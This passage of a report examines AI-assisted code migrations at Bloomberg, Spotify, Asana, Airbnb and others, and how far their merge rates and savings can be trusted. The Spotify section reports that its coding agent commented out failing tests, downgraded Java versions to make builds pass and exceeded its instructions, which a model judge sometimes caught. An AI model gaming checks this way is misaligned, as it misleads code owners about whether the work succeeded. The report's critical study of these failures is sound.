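To guard against missing tests, Slack instructed the model to return as many tests as the original file had. People also checked the generated code before merging it. Each night, the system sorted converted files by the share of their tests that passed, so that developers could start with the best ones. This was practical, but an acceptance rate based only on the files they chose would have been far higher than 22%.

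Asana finished the same kind of migration much faster with newer models. *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026) reports that the company ran up to four of OpenAI's Codex agents at once, with a five-sentence prompt. The work took about a week and a half of engineering time. Engineers had to step in mainly because of slow and unreliable tools, including a coding-rules check that could take more than ten minutes.

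OpenAI's *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026) adds that an engineer reviewed every proposed change. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that, according to an Asana manager, more than 3,000 files remained at that stage. The company had already converted about a quarter of the original total, choosing the files that were easiest to migrate or most often edited. A week and a half of engineering time spread over 3,000 files comes to about 72 seconds each, including setting up the agents and fixing problems. Human review of each file must therefore have been brief, although Asana reports that it also improved its test coverage.

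### Figures from 2025 and 2026

By November 2025, Airbnb had used AI for 12 more migrations, by Covey-Brandt's count, covering a million lines of code and saving an estimated seven or more developer-years. LeadDev's *AI-accelerated migrations at scale* (2025), a summary of the talk, lists review bottlenecks among the new problems. Under a principle Airbnb calls "be a host", the people running a migration take responsibility for it on behalf of other teams. Those teams don't have to do the conversion, but someone still has to review the results.

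In a 2026 talk that DX's *Beyond the CLI* reproduces, Airbnb managers reported dozens of migrations and an average speed-up of about five times. The Enzyme migration was faster than that, taking six weeks of work instead of an estimated year and a half, so it was probably not typical. The managers also said that the share of changes causing failures had fallen as AI use grew, but that figure covers all of Airbnb's development, and migrations could have a different failure rate. They did not give an acceptance rate for migrations.

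Amazon is ending support for the tool behind the 79%, as Sharma confirms in *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement*. A newer product, AWS Transform, can also carry out migrations that customers define themselves. In a December 2025 talk, transcribed by Kazuya in *Best practices for performing custom code transformation with agentic AI*, an AWS product manager described a campaign in which a central team runs the tool and sends the results to the owning teams for review. Amazon's streaming service Twitch had more than 900 applications to migrate and had expected the work to take 11 developer-years by hand.

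Amazon's more recent success figures come from customers. AWS reports a "90% efficacy rate" for Air Canada's upgrades of Node.js, software that runs JavaScript programs, and says thousands of customers have saved a total of 810 developer-years. Neither figure is a newer version of the 79%. Amazon's researchers have also released *MigrationBench* (2025), a collection of 5,102 open-source Java repositories that outsiders can use to count a migration tool's failures as well as its successes.

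### What company figures can establish

These accounts are good evidence that AI-assisted migrations can work at scale. Airbnb and Asana removed Enzyme, which engineers can confirm by searching the code. Amazon can check which version of Java its systems run. These results are more reliable than acceptance rates because they don't depend on which changes the company decided to count.

The time and cost savings are much less certain. Asana estimated that doing its migration by hand would have cost about $6 million. Gergely reports that Asana multiplied a generous estimate of the time per file by the number of files, without allowing for engineers to get faster with practice. The projected five years also reflected the migration's low priority, since Asana had not planned to keep a team on it full-time.

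Companies also have reasons to publicise their successes. Amazon was selling the tool it described, and Asana wrote its account as part of a partnership with OpenAI. Failed attempts receive less attention, although *How Uber Executed A JUnit Migration at Massive Scale* (Mishra and Vejju, 2026) reports that Uber tried generative AI for a large test migration and went back to rules. Gergely nevertheless lists that migration as an AI success.

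None of the published percentages measures how often the merged code was correct. To estimate that, a company would have to track the changes after release and count the faults, including any that a weakened test had missed. It would also need to report how many applications or files it considered, attempted and sent for review. Corchero and colleagues give the number considered for Bloomberg's change of build tool and for a second migration, which changed how the company packages its Python code and had about 1,900 candidate repositories.

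## What happened to 2,333 pull requests at Bloomberg

Unlike Amazon and Airbnb, Bloomberg has published how many AI-assisted pull requests its owning teams merged, rejected and left alone. Corchero and colleagues ran two campaigns under a programme called Automated Uplift. One moved C++ projects from an older build tool to CMake, which is widely used outside the company. The other updated Python programs to the company's current packaging method, in which each program comes with a list of the libraries it needs.

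The team sent the pull requests between November 2025 and 30 April 2026 and recorded the outcomes on 30 June, so every owner had at least two months to respond.

| Outcome by 30 June 2026 | C++ build tool | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 698 (34.2%) | 31 (10.5%) |
| Rejected | 165 (8.1%) | 64 (21.8%) |
| No decision | 1,176 (57.7%) | 199 (67.7%) |

Owners had made no decision on 1,375 (59%) of the 2,333 pull requests. When they did decide, they merged 81% of the C++ changes but only 33% of the Python ones, so inattention cannot fully explain why the Python campaign did worse.

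Both migrations were far from complete, with merged changes amounting to about 10% of the candidate repositories for C++ and less than 2% for Python. But the number of merged C++ pull requests was still rising at a constant rate when the count ended, two months after the last pull request went out, so the final merge rate will probably be higher than 34.2%.

### How the pipeline divided the work

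Bloomberg used to publish instructions and ask every team to do its own migration. A central team now writes those instructions for a pipeline, a chain of programs that produces the pull requests. When an engineer solves a problem in one repository, the solution goes into the pipeline and helps with similar repositories.

The pipeline first uses conventional code to sort each repository into an "archetype", a group that needs the same kind of change, and to gather the facts the model will need. The model only extracts particular data or edits particular files, using the material it receives. Conventional code then checks the result. Each archetype has its own prompt, data collection and validation rules. In one C++ archetype, the old build files were so regular that the team did not need the model.

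The pipeline also stops if it finds something it cannot migrate safely, such as a dependency it cannot resolve or several packages in one repository. In the easiest of three Python archetypes, where programs lacked only some descriptive data, it produced a pull request for 77 of 96 tasks (80%). In the other two, it did so for 135 of 241 (56%). Most failures were deliberate stops, which do not appear in the table of outcomes, so the 10.5% merge rate excludes many of the riskiest Python repositories.

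Corchero and colleagues concluded that an archetype with about 20 repositories or fewer did not justify its own prompts and rules, because engineering them would take more effort than it saved. They recommend sending the owners of those repositories a rough draft to finish.

### Letting the model write more but not check

During the campaigns, the team moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the more capable Opus 4.6 and had to decide which parts of the pipeline the new model could replace. The team's rule was to expand the model's role in generating content but not in verifying it.

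The older model could not reliably work out which libraries a Python program imports, so engineers had spent weeks writing conventional code to do that first. Opus 4.6 could handle many of these cases directly. After each upgrade, the team reviewed such workarounds and kept one only if it made the pipeline's results more reproducible or its faults easier to find. Engineers then spent more time making the instructions precise. The average run for a Python pull request rose from 4.1 to 7.7 minutes, but the later repositories were also harder, so the model may not be the cause.

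Conventional code handled validation throughout. This makes sense because a later check may catch the model's mistake in an edit, but a mistake that a faulty check misses goes straight to the owner. A fixed check also behaves the same way after a model upgrade, whereas a model that judges edits could become more lenient without anyone choosing that. Google was less strict in its identifier migrations, where one of the six automatic checks used the model to judge whether an edit was necessary.

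The campaigns did not test the rule, however, because Bloomberg had no comparison pipeline in which a model did the validating. During the same months, the team also changed its validation rules, prompts and other code, often at the same time as it changed the model, so we cannot tell from the results how much any one change helped.

Fixed checks are also limited to catching errors that show up before the code goes live. This limit mattered much more for Python than for C++.

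### Feedback loop depth

Corchero and colleagues use the term "feedback loop depth" for how far an error can travel before it reaches the first check that can catch it. A loop is shallow if the pipeline finds the error and deep if the error shows up only in production.

In the C++ migration, the pipeline built every project and ran its unit tests before opening a pull request. If the model converted a build file but left out a library the project needed, the build failed, and the project's owner never had to deal with the mistake. Some errors could still get through. For instance, a missing optimisation setting might leave a program correct but slow. But for this kind of change, a successful build is strong evidence that the new file works.

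Python programs usually load a library only when they reach the line that imports it. If a program uses a spreadsheet library only to write a monthly report, and the model leaves that library off the list, the package still builds and the program still starts. The change therefore passes the packaging checks and the smoke tests, which briefly check whether software runs at all. The owner merges and deploys it, and the program fails at the end of the month when it tries to write the report.

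Bloomberg's engineers had a related problem with library versions. The company groups its production machines into clusters with different versions installed, so a program could work on one cluster and break on another.

To find such errors earlier, the team fed records from running programs into the Python pipeline. Startup logs showed which scripts people actually ran and which version of Python they used. Other records revealed plugin libraries that programs loaded only while running, which a scan of the source code had missed. The pipeline also stopped treating libraries used only in tests as firm requirements. Corchero and colleagues consider these records essential, but they did not compare results with and without them. The records also miss code that did not run while the company was collecting them, so if the monthly report did not run in that period, the spreadsheet library will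 not appear.

The depth of the loop affects what an owner has to do. A C++ owner mostly reviews a build file that already works, but a Python owner has to deploy the change to find out whether it works, and deal with the consequences if it doesn't. That owner could reasonably reject the change or wait, even if the model had made no mistake.

### What the merge rate misses

The team followed up on the 51 repositories whose owners had rejected a Python pull request and found that 34 of the owners had later completed the migration themselves. In 14 of those cases, they reused most of the changes from the rejected pull request.

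A common reason for closing the pipeline's pull requests was that owners could not add their own edits to them, so even a small correction required a new pull request. One developer called the original "very useful" but said one of its changes had broken some unit tests. The developer used an AI coding tool to fix the problem, and the tool mistakenly opened a new pull request, which the developer merged instead.

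Bloomberg's 10.5% merge rate for Python is hard to compare with Google's results. When a developer at Google corrected the model's change before merging it, Ziftci and colleagues counted it as begun by the model and finished by people. At Bloomberg, the same correction could cause a useful pull request to be counted as rejected. The 10.5% may therefore be closer to the share of pull requests accepted without edits than to an ordinary merge rate.

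Adding the 34 later migrations to the 31 merged pull requests gives 65 successes, or about 22% of the 294 sent. Adding only the 14 later migrations that reused most of the AI's work gives about 15%. The 22% figure probably overstates the pipeline's effect, since some of the other 20 owners might have migrated without it. But even a rejected pull request can show an owner what needs to change, so 15% could be too low. Both figures are below the C++ campaign's 34.2%, though the team reported no similar follow-up for the rejected C++ changes.

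Bots that update software libraries present the same difficulty. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,677 cases in which a Java project adopted a fixed version of a library that had a security flaw. Only 8.5% were in projects that had turned on routine version updates from Dependabot, a bot that proposes upgrades as pull requests. Counting only the merged pull requests from that feature would therefore have missed more than 90% of the adoptions.

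A merge rate can also make a model look better than it is. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined 364 merged pull requests that AI agents wrote for open-source projects. In 15.4% of them, a reviewer either asked for changes that the agent then made or added corrections directly. Corchero and colleagues do not report how much help the 729 merged changes needed, or whether any later caused faults.

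### Pull requests that nobody answered

The 1,375 pull requests without a decision are the largest group and the hardest to interpret. Corchero and colleagues attribute many of them to low priority. Neither migration had a deadline or a security reason, and the owner carried the risk of deploying the change.

That explanation is plausible, but the team had only informal comments from developers to support it. Some owners may have distrusted the change, others may have been waiting for a convenient time to deploy it, and a few may never have noticed it. The outcome looks the same in each case, but only distrust would be a judgement about the AI's work.

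In open-source projects, a missing response is weak evidence about the quality of the code. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, studied a sample of 600 unmerged pull requests from AI agents and found that 228 had received no meaningful human attention. Peralta and colleagues examined 353 rejections and found clear failures by the agent in 36% and causes such as duplicate work or inactivity in 31%. The remaining third had no visible explanation. Code owners at Bloomberg are employees reviewing their own company's code, so these proportions may not apply to them. Still, the findings suggest that it would be a serious mistake to treat every unmerged pull request as a failure of the model.

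Bloomberg could learn more by asking a random sample of the owners who didn't respond whether they had looked at the pull request and what would have persuaded them to merge it. Corchero and colleagues acknowledge that they did no structured research of this kind.

### Was receiving the changes the bottleneck?

Corchero and colleagues conclude that the main constraint on a migration is now the effort owners spend reviewing, testing and deploying the changes, rather than the production of pull requests. The timing of the merges supports this conclusion. The pipeline sent its pull requests in a few short batches, but owners merged them at a steady pace. If production had been the constraint, owners would have merged each batch and then waited for more.

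Bloomberg saw a similar pattern in its wider use of AI. Zhang (2025) reported in *What We Learned Deploying AI within Bloomberg’s Engineering Organization* that after the company introduced AI tools, the average number of open pull requests rose and merging them took longer. Zhang, who leads the company's technology infrastructure department, gave no figures.

Larger studies have found the same problem at other companies. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, adopting AI agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%. The number of tasks completed and put into production showed no statistically significant increase, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also found that large gains in writing code shrank before the software reached users. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and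 human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At such a low value, extra AI output achieves little unless people can do more work too.

Giving reviewers AI tools may not be enough to solve this. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, which found no link between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. Developers preferred other remedies, such as more support for reviewers and more checking of changes before review.

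These studies mostly concern ordinary development, where a team usually wants the changes it reviews. The code owners at Bloomberg had not asked for the changes they were sent. Some may have lacked the time to review them, and others may have had time but no reason to do it. Extra reviewers would help the first group, while the second would need a deadline or a clearer benefit.

The same change can also look like a saving to the company and a loss to the owner. Suppose reviewing, testing and deploying the AI's version of a C++ change takes half a day, against the estimated two days for doing it by hand. The company saves a day and a half compared with a manual migration, but an owner who had no plans to migrate loses half a day.

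The conclusion also depends on whether producing a change includes testing it. Corchero and colleagues say that better generation would not have changed the outcomes much, which may be true if generation means only writing the edits. But the developer whose unit tests broke had received a change that the pipeline had not fully tested. The team now plans to run each Python project's own tests before opening a pull request, which adds work to production but should reduce the work for the developers who receive the changes.

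The production of pull requests was also limited. The number sent equaled only about 30% of the C++ candidates and 15% of the Python ones. But 1,375 pull requests were undecided, so sending more of the same kind would mainly have lengthened the queue.

### Why the two campaigns differ

It is harder to say how much feedback loop depth contributed to the gap between the two merge rates, because the campaigns differed in several other ways:

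- The C++ projects fell into a few similar archetypes, so a correction for one repository often worked for many others. The Python programs fell into 18 archetypes, with many one-off cases.
- The C++ campaign started earlier, which gave some owners more time to respond.
- A part-time engineer helped with reviews in the C++ campaign.
- Owners may have considered a change of build tool less risky than a change to how their programs run.

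Any of these could have raised the C++ merge rate. The engineer's help might also explain part of the steady pace of merges, if owners tended to act when contacted. Corchero and colleagues acknowledge that two campaigns are too few to separate the causes.

They also designed, built and ran the system they evaluated, defined the archetypes and estimated the costs. This matters more for the explanations than for the counts of merged and rejected pull requests. A team that built a migration system may find it easier to believe that owners were busy than that owners disliked the changes. On the other hand, the team published a 10.5% merge rate that it could easily have left out.

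A controlled comparison would be fairly simple to run within the Python campaign. The pipeline could randomly choose half of the repositories, run each project's own tests before opening a pull request there, and tell the owner the result. Both halves would have the same start date, support and mix of archetypes, so a higher merge rate in the tested half would be good evidence that earlier checks make owners more willing to accept a change.

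### Unrequested and invited changes

Bloomberg had trouble with unrequested pull requests before it used language models for migrations. *User-Centric Deployment of Automated Program Repair at Bloomberg* (Williams, Mechtaev and colleagues, 2023) reports that an automated tool for removing old feature flags, which are similar to Google's experiment flags, had an acceptance rate of only 5–8%. The paper calls the tool's output "blind pull requests" because the tool didn't take into account what the owners were working on or which reviewer knew the code.

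In the same study, only 12% of 34 surveyed engineers preferred to receive automatic fixes as new pull requests. The largest group, 36%, wanted them inside a pull request that was already open. The researchers built a tool that did this, suggesting fixes only for the lines an engineer was changing and those nearby. In a trial, 11 engineers accepted about 75% of its suggestions. People who volunteer for a trial are probably more receptive than usual, so everyday acceptance might be lower. A migration also cannot rely on this method, because much of the code it has to change is code nobody is currently editing.

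A later Bloomberg tool instead let the owners decide how many changes they received. *Pomona* (Williams, Evripiotis and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that looks for small problems, such as unused code and outdated comments, and proposes repairs. One team tried it for three months, with a goal of one pull request a day. A team member started the agent by hand for each pull request so that the team could control the number. Google had capped the weekly output of its JUnit migration for much the same reason, but the migration's engineers set that limit.

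The team merged 32 of Pomona's 39 pull requests (82%), including 28 that needed no further edits. Half of the 39 were closed within 2 hours and 14 minutes. Four of the seven rejected pull requests were duplicates, created because someone ran the agent again before the team reviewed its earlier work. Excluding the duplicates, the team merged 91%.

Besides being requested, Pomona's repairs were much easier to judge than a Python packaging change, so the difference between the 10% and 82% merge rates can't be attributed only to whether the change was requested. Two-thirds of the repairs fixed rule violations that a conventional checking program had found, and the system prioritized repairs that were easy to review. The study covered one team that had chosen to use the tool, and it had no comparison group that received the same repairs without asking for them.

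Pomona's size limit is a small example of why Bloomberg prefers fixed checks. The agent's instructions set a target of about 10 lines per change, but the median was 37 lines and the largest was 168. The team found that some of the larger changes were still easy to review, so it raised the limit to 100 lines. It also added a conventional check that rejects anything longer, instead of relying on the agent to follow the limit.

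Williams and colleagues also surveyed 12 engineers who had not used Pomona. Ten wanted to try it, but eight of the 12 were willing to review only two or three of its pull requests a week. One engineer feared that it would "create more open PRs for actual humans to handle". A team that owned ten repositories and accepted migration changes at the same rate would need about a month to finish a single migration, with no room for any other automated changes.

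The evidence from Bloomberg is less independent than the number of studies suggests, because the researchers David Williams, Serkan Kirbas and Federica Sarro worked on both of these studies and on the migration campaigns.

Corchero and colleagues now want to let teams request migrations with a deep feedback loop when the teams are ready to deploy and check the changes. For shallow ones, they plan to look for other ways to get owners involved. Meta lets some low-risk automated changes merge without human review, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026). Skipping review would be hard to justify for Bloomberg's Python changes, because the pipeline cannot test whether they work in production. Waiting for requests avoids imposing the risk of a production failure on owners who aren't ready for it. But teams that see little benefit in a migration may never ask for it, and Bloomberg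 would then have to keep supporting the old packaging system alongside the new one.

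## Migrations by unattended agents at Spotify

Like Bloomberg, Spotify had trouble with owners who left migration changes unanswered. To solve this, it began merging many of the changes without asking the owners, even before it used language models. When an AI agent later took over some of the editing, people were already reading only some of the changes.

### Fleet Management before the agent

Spotify began investing in this system, called Fleet Management, in 2021. A team that releases a new version of a library is expected to update all the code that uses it, instead of asking other teams to do it. The migration driver originally supplied a script that edited code and a list of repositories to run it on. A program called Fleetshift ran the script on a copy of each repository and opened a pull request with the result. Around half of Spotify's pull requests have come from Fleet Management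 since mid-2024.

Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that the company had merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes by June 2026, the vast majority with no human involved. Most were probably simple scripted edits, such as library upgrades, so the total is weak evidence of how much Spotify trusts AI-written code.

The author of a change decides whether it merges automatically once its tests pass. In 2023, Spotify described further safeguards. The change could merge only during the owning team's working hours, and the most critical repositories had extra checks. Another program alerted the change's author if too many failed releases followed automatic merges.

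Owners could opt out of automatic merging, but they had to give a reason, and they had done so for only about 50 of the company's thousands of repositories. Some teams asked why certain changes still needed their approval. This suggests they saw little value in reading routine upgrades, although the low number of opt-outs is also partly due to automatic merging being the default.

Automatic merging made tests more important. In Anthropic's *Office Hours*, an interview series, Spotify's chief architect, Niklas Gustavsson, said teams could once be "a bit sloppy" about automated tests because they could check each pull request themselves. Spotify then told teams that most automated changes would merge without anyone on the team seeing them. Teams therefore had to express what they knew about their code as tests instead of applying it during review.

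### Replacing the script with Honk

Scripts updated about 70% of Spotify's software in under a week, but the remaining 30% had too many special cases for scripts to handle. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026*, a report on a talk by Spotify engineers Jo Kelly-Fenton and Aleksandar Mitic, explains that the company built its coding agent, Honk, for these cases. Honk replaced only the script that edited the code. Fleet Management still chose the repositories, opened the pull requests, and handled review and merging.

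The agent works unattended, so nobody corrects it between the instruction and the pull request. An early version could take only ten turns per session, with up to three retries, and often ran out of turns when a change in one file required edits in many others. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) reports that the company then switched to Anthropic's Claude Code and had used it for about 50 migrations by November 2025.

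Drivers had to anticipate problems when they wrote the instruction. For example, if an instruction called for a language feature that some repositories' version of Java lacked, the agent would try to use the feature anyway unless the driver had told it to skip those repositories. At that stage, the agent could run checks and a short list of commands, but it could not search the company's documentation or other code, so drivers had to put the relevant facts in the prompt. Spotify said it was "flying mostly by intuition", with no structured way to compare prompts or models.

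Spotify reported that the agent saved 60–90% of the time needed to write these migrations by hand, but did not say whether this figure accounted for the owners' review time. The title of Anthropic's *Spotify cuts migration time by 90% with Claude Agent SDK* gives only the top of that range. Anthropic sells the model behind Honk, and Spotify now sells Honk and Fleetshift to other companies, so both have reasons to emphasise the best results.

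### Three kinds of failure

The third part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* ranks the agent's possible failures from least to most harmful:

1. The agent produces no pull request. At worst, someone has to make the change by hand.
2. The agent produces a pull request that fails its automatic checks. An engineer then has to decide whether to repair half-working code or discard it.
3. The agent produces a pull request that passes its checks but does the wrong thing. If nobody notices, the error can break the software in production.

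Given this ranking, it is sensible for an agent to stop when unsure, as Bloomberg's pipeline does. But counting merged pull requests leaves out the mildest failures and treats the worst ones as successes.

A wrong change that passes its checks is hard to spot, partly because the checks have already removed the obvious errors and the remaining ones are spread over many reviewers. Suppose a migration sends out 1,000 pull requests, ten of them wrong. A typical team at Spotify maintains a few dozen repositories. If the errors were randomly distributed, a team that received 30 of the pull requests would have about a 74% chance of getting no faulty ones. Most teams would see only correct changes, and could reasonably start reading less carefully.

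ZenML's *Autonomous Codebase Migration at Scale Using LLM-Powered Agents* (2025), a summary of an earlier Spotify talk, describes an error of this kind. The migration replaced a client, the object a program uses to call another service. The program should have created the client once, at startup, and reused it. The agent's version created a new one inside a function, so every call opened a new set of network connections. Each call still worked and the change passed the build, but under heavy traffic the extra connections could have overwhelmed the other service. To catch the error, a reviewer would have had to notice that a correct-looking line was in the wrong place.

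### Shortcuts and the checking loop

Some failures occurred because the agent found an easier way to pass the checks. Kelly-Fenton and Mitic said that it would comment out failing tests so that they no longer ran, or switch a project to an older version of Java. Both can make a build succeed, but switching to an older version defeats the purpose of a migration to a newer one.

In late 2025, Spotify's checks worked as follows:

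1. The agent edited the code and called a single tool to check it.
2. The tool examined the repository and chose the right checking programs, which Spotify calls verifiers. For example, a file named `pom.xml` indicates a project built with Maven, a Java build tool, so the Maven verifier would start.
3. The verifiers checked the code's formatting, built the program and ran its tests. They returned the most relevant error messages, or a short confirmation if everything passed.
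4. The agent used any errors to revise its edits and tried again.
5. After the verifiers had finished, a model judge compared the edits with the original instruction and accepted or vetoed them.
6. The system ran the relevant checks once more before opening a pull request. If any failed, it opened none and showed the user an error.

The agent could call the checking tool but could not see which verifiers the tool used or how they worked, so it did not have to handle several build systems and long error logs. The agent could still take shortcuts, because it could edit the tests that the verifiers ran.

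The judge was meant to catch such edits. It can detect a deleted test, for example, because the deletion appears in the list of changes but not in the instruction. Spotify found that the judge most often vetoed changes because the agent had gone beyond its instructions, for instance by reorganising code or disabling unreliable tests. But the judge received only the instruction and the edits, and according to ZenML it accepted the change that opened new connections on every call. That change did what the driver had asked for, but in a harmful way.

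### Why Spotify removed the judge

Across thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, and in half of those the agent corrected its work and produced a change that the judge accepted.

These figures show that the judge affected the results, but not how often it was right. The agent might have removed a useful edit to get past a mistaken veto, and some of the changes that never passed might have been correct. Spotify had not formally evaluated the judge. Engineers could have done so by assessing a random sample of accepted and vetoed changes without knowing the verdicts, then counting the bad changes the judge had accepted and the good ones it had vetoed.

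By March 2026, Spotify had removed the judge. Kelly-Fenton and Mitic said that it had been too rigid and had blocked valid changes, and that as models improved, putting checking instructions in the prompt was enough. Gustavsson cited only the improvement in models.

The two explanations are compatible, because a judge that never changes becomes less useful as the agent improves. For example, a judge might catch 80% of bad changes and wrongly block 10% of good ones. If 30 out of 100 changes are bad, it vetoes 24 bad changes and 7 good ones, so most of its vetoes are correct. If only 5 are bad, it vetoes 4 bad changes and 9 or 10 good ones. Engineers would then find the judge too rigid even though it was no stricter than before.

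Gustavsson also recalled that the judge had raised the success rate of pull requests from roughly 20–30% to 80%. This is hard to reconcile with the veto figures. Suppose 100 sessions each produce a change for the judge to assess, and 30 of the changes are good. Even if all 25 vetoes are correct and the agent repairs half of the vetoed changes, only about 49% of the resulting pull requests will be good. Gustavsson may have been describing an earlier version of the system, or using a different definition of success. Either way, his figure is weak evidence that the judge was effective, because he gave it from memory and didn't account for what else had changed.

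The removal is also weak evidence against model judges in general, because Spotify has published no comparison of faults before and after it and was changing other checks too. At first, Honk's working environment lacked some passwords that tests needed and could not build iPhone apps. Spotify later had Honk send its edits to the company's normal build system and open a pull request only after they passed there. This should greatly reduce the number of pull requests that fail their checks, but it wouldn't catch a wrong change that the project's tests miss.

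Spotify let a model validate changes and later stopped, whereas Bloomberg never allowed it. Besides fixed checks, Spotify still relied on instructions for the agent to check its own work. An agent that has misunderstood the task may repeat the misunderstanding when it checks the result.

### The dataset migration

A migration that Spotify began around the end of 2025 shows how much work can return to people when automatic checks are missing. The company wanted to replace two heavily used datasets about its users. About 1,800 data pipelines (programs that process data and pass on the results) read directly from them. The fourth part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes how one team used Honk to move the pipelines to the new datasets within six months.

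The pipelines used three frameworks. Two, BigQuery Runner and dbt, are based on the database language SQL, and Spotify's teams used them in fairly consistent ways. The third, Scio, gives programmers much more freedom, and its pipelines varied so widely that the driver could not write one instruction to cover them. The team stopped trying to migrate Scio pipelines with Honk.

For the other two frameworks, the team first asked Claude to turn a migration guide written for engineers into instructions for the agent. The guide did not specify how every field in the old datasets mapped to the new ones, so Honk guessed, often incorrectly. The team then added tables of all the mappings, and the migration went well in most repositories. Preparing these instructions took more time than any other part of setting up the migration.

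Some fields had no single correct replacement. For example, an old dataset might have one field for a user's country, while the new one distinguishes between where the user registered and where they listen. Reports on royalties and advertising might need different fields. In these cases, the team told Honk to leave the field unchanged and add a comment with a link to the guide for engineers. The owning team then chose the replacement during review. This limited the agent's work to decisions the driver could make in advance, and the comments showed reviewers where their knowledge was needed.

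Reviewers still had to check the rest. BigQuery Runner and dbt pipelines rarely had build-time tests, so Honk could not test its work, and the owning teams tested it by hand before merging. Spotify had dropped Scio pipelines, which had more tests, from the automated migration because they varied too much. The agent therefore worked on the code that was easiest to describe but hardest to check automatically.

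This created what Corchero and colleagues would call a deep feedback loop. A query that reads the wrong field can run without an error and return believable numbers. To catch the error, the owner would have to compare the new results with the old ones and know which differences to expect.

The team rolled out 240 automated pull requests. One pull request can cover several pipelines in the same repository, so Honk did not necessarily migrate 240 of the 1,800 pipelines. Spotify doesn't report how many of the pull requests the owners edited or how many hours they spent testing.

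Without those hours, the estimated saving is unreliable. Spotify estimated that the whole migration would have taken about ten engineering weeks by hand, and says it saved ten weeks. Both figures can be right only if writing the instructions, testing the results and migrating the Scio pipelines took almost no time. The estimate for manual work also seems low, since ten 40-hour weeks allow only about 13 minutes per pipeline. It may have covered the editing but not the testing.

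### More changes than people could review

Around the autumn of 2025, Honk took three months to reach 1,000 merged pull requests. By March 2026, it took ten days. Only part of this growth came from migrations. Engineers had also begun to request individual changes from the agent in Slack, and ZenML's *Fleet-Wide Autonomous Code Migrations with AI Coding Agents* (2026) attributes the faster rate to this broader use. People are more likely to want to merge a change they asked for than one they received from a migration.

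Honk was probably not the main cause of the overload, either. Its 1,000 merged changes every ten days came to about one a month for each of Spotify's 2,900 engineers. But pull requests from all sources had become 76% more frequent by May 2026, as engineers used AI for their everyday work. In a talk that month, transcribed in Sozai's *Coding is no longer the constraint*, Gustavsson said one of developers' most frequent complaints was "too many freaking PRs to review".

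Spotify responded by letting drivers approve their own pull requests, at least in some cases. ZenML reports that this applies to drivers who are experts in the subject, and that code owners can still see the changes. The company also closes pull requests that have gone unanswered for too long and has built an inbox that helps engineers decide what to review first. In March 2026, it was considering merging documentation changes automatically.

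Letting drivers approve their own changes avoids a delay but removes the reviewer most likely to know something the driver doesn't. A driver who misunderstands a component may write a faulty instruction and then approve the faulty result. Google's global approvers also lacked local knowledge, but they could rely on the edits being rule-based and similar to one another. Spotify's arrangement would be safer if a colleague spot-checked the changes, as in Chromium's process.

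Self-approval removes the owner's review but keeps the driver's. Drivers were already reading many of Honk's changes before the owners saw them. According to ZenML, this was meant to keep owners from tiring of poor AI-written changes, and it let drivers notice errors that recurred across repositories. If 50 repositories had the same library conflict, the driver could add an example to the instruction and rerun the agent on all 50. An owner who saw only one failure would have had less reason to suspect a common cause.

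Closing old pull requests mainly helps owners manage their queues. It doesn't migrate the code, so the old version remains in use and someone must try again later. It also makes merge rates harder to interpret, because a request that an owner never opened can be counted the same as one the owner refused.

Spotify plans to make its code more uniform in the longer term. Groups of senior engineers choose standard technologies, and Honk helps move the remaining code to them. Instructions for some migrations had grown to several pages, with separate directions for different Java versions and libraries. Removing those differences would shorten the instructions and make the agent's edits more alike, so a reviewer could spot an unusual one more easily. Spotify has also been moving code from thousands of small repositories into a few large ones, where it can enforce common rules.

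### Approval and automatic merging later in 2026

By May 2026, Spotify was approving some pull requests without human review when it considered them safe enough. Gustavsson did not give the criteria or say how many of these changes an agent had written. ZenML describes deciding which changes to merge automatically as an open problem, especially as agents write more complex code.

A recent Java migration across Spotify's backend services took three days. Such upgrades typically took months when each team made its own changes. Given that speed, Spotify probably merged much of the migration without waiting for the code's owners, although it has not published the share merged this way.

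InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the growth in merged changes led Spotify to review its quality controls. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Singer, who heads technology and platforms at the company, describes an automated upgrade of a software library that year that passed Spotify's checks but failed in production, affecting users. Singer does not say whether an agent or a script made the change. Library upgrades are among the simplest changes that Spotify automates, and it has merged them without review for years. Honk's edits are more complex, so a weak set of tests has more opportunities to miss an error in them.

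Spotify is now strengthening its safeguards and expanding its ability to roll software back to an earlier version. It is also scheduling automated changes during the owning teams' working hours. The company had already described this scheduling rule in 2023, so the rule had either lapsed or not covered every automated change. Scheduling makes it more likely that someone who knows the component will be at work when a fault appears, though it cannot prevent the fault.

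## Google's processor and machine-learning framework migrations: what automatic checks can replace

Spotify's faulty library upgrade passed the company's checks but failed in production. When Google moved its software to a new type of processor, its engineers built a system to catch such failures automatically. The system monitors each program after release and takes it off the new machines if something goes wrong. In the later stages of the migration, Google approved many of the changes centrally, without asking the teams that owned the code.

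### What the move to Arm involved

Google's servers long relied on x86, the instruction set that Intel and AMD chips use, but the company has added servers whose chips use a different one, called Arm. Google wants most of its programs to run on both, so that its scheduling system can place work on whichever machines are free.

In *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*, Christopher, Crossan and colleagues (2025) studied 38,156 commits, or merged changes, from this migration. They sorted the commits with a version of Google's Gemini model, which read them in batches of 100, proposed 20 categories for each batch and condensed the proposals to 50. People then helped reduce the list to 16, and the model assigned each commit to a category. This table combines those categories. Its smaller totals are approximate because the researchers do not report how often the model chose correctly.

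| Type of change | Commits | Share of changed lines | Share of commits generated by rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 378 | 3% | about 14% |
| Tests | 1,579 | 7% | about 44% |
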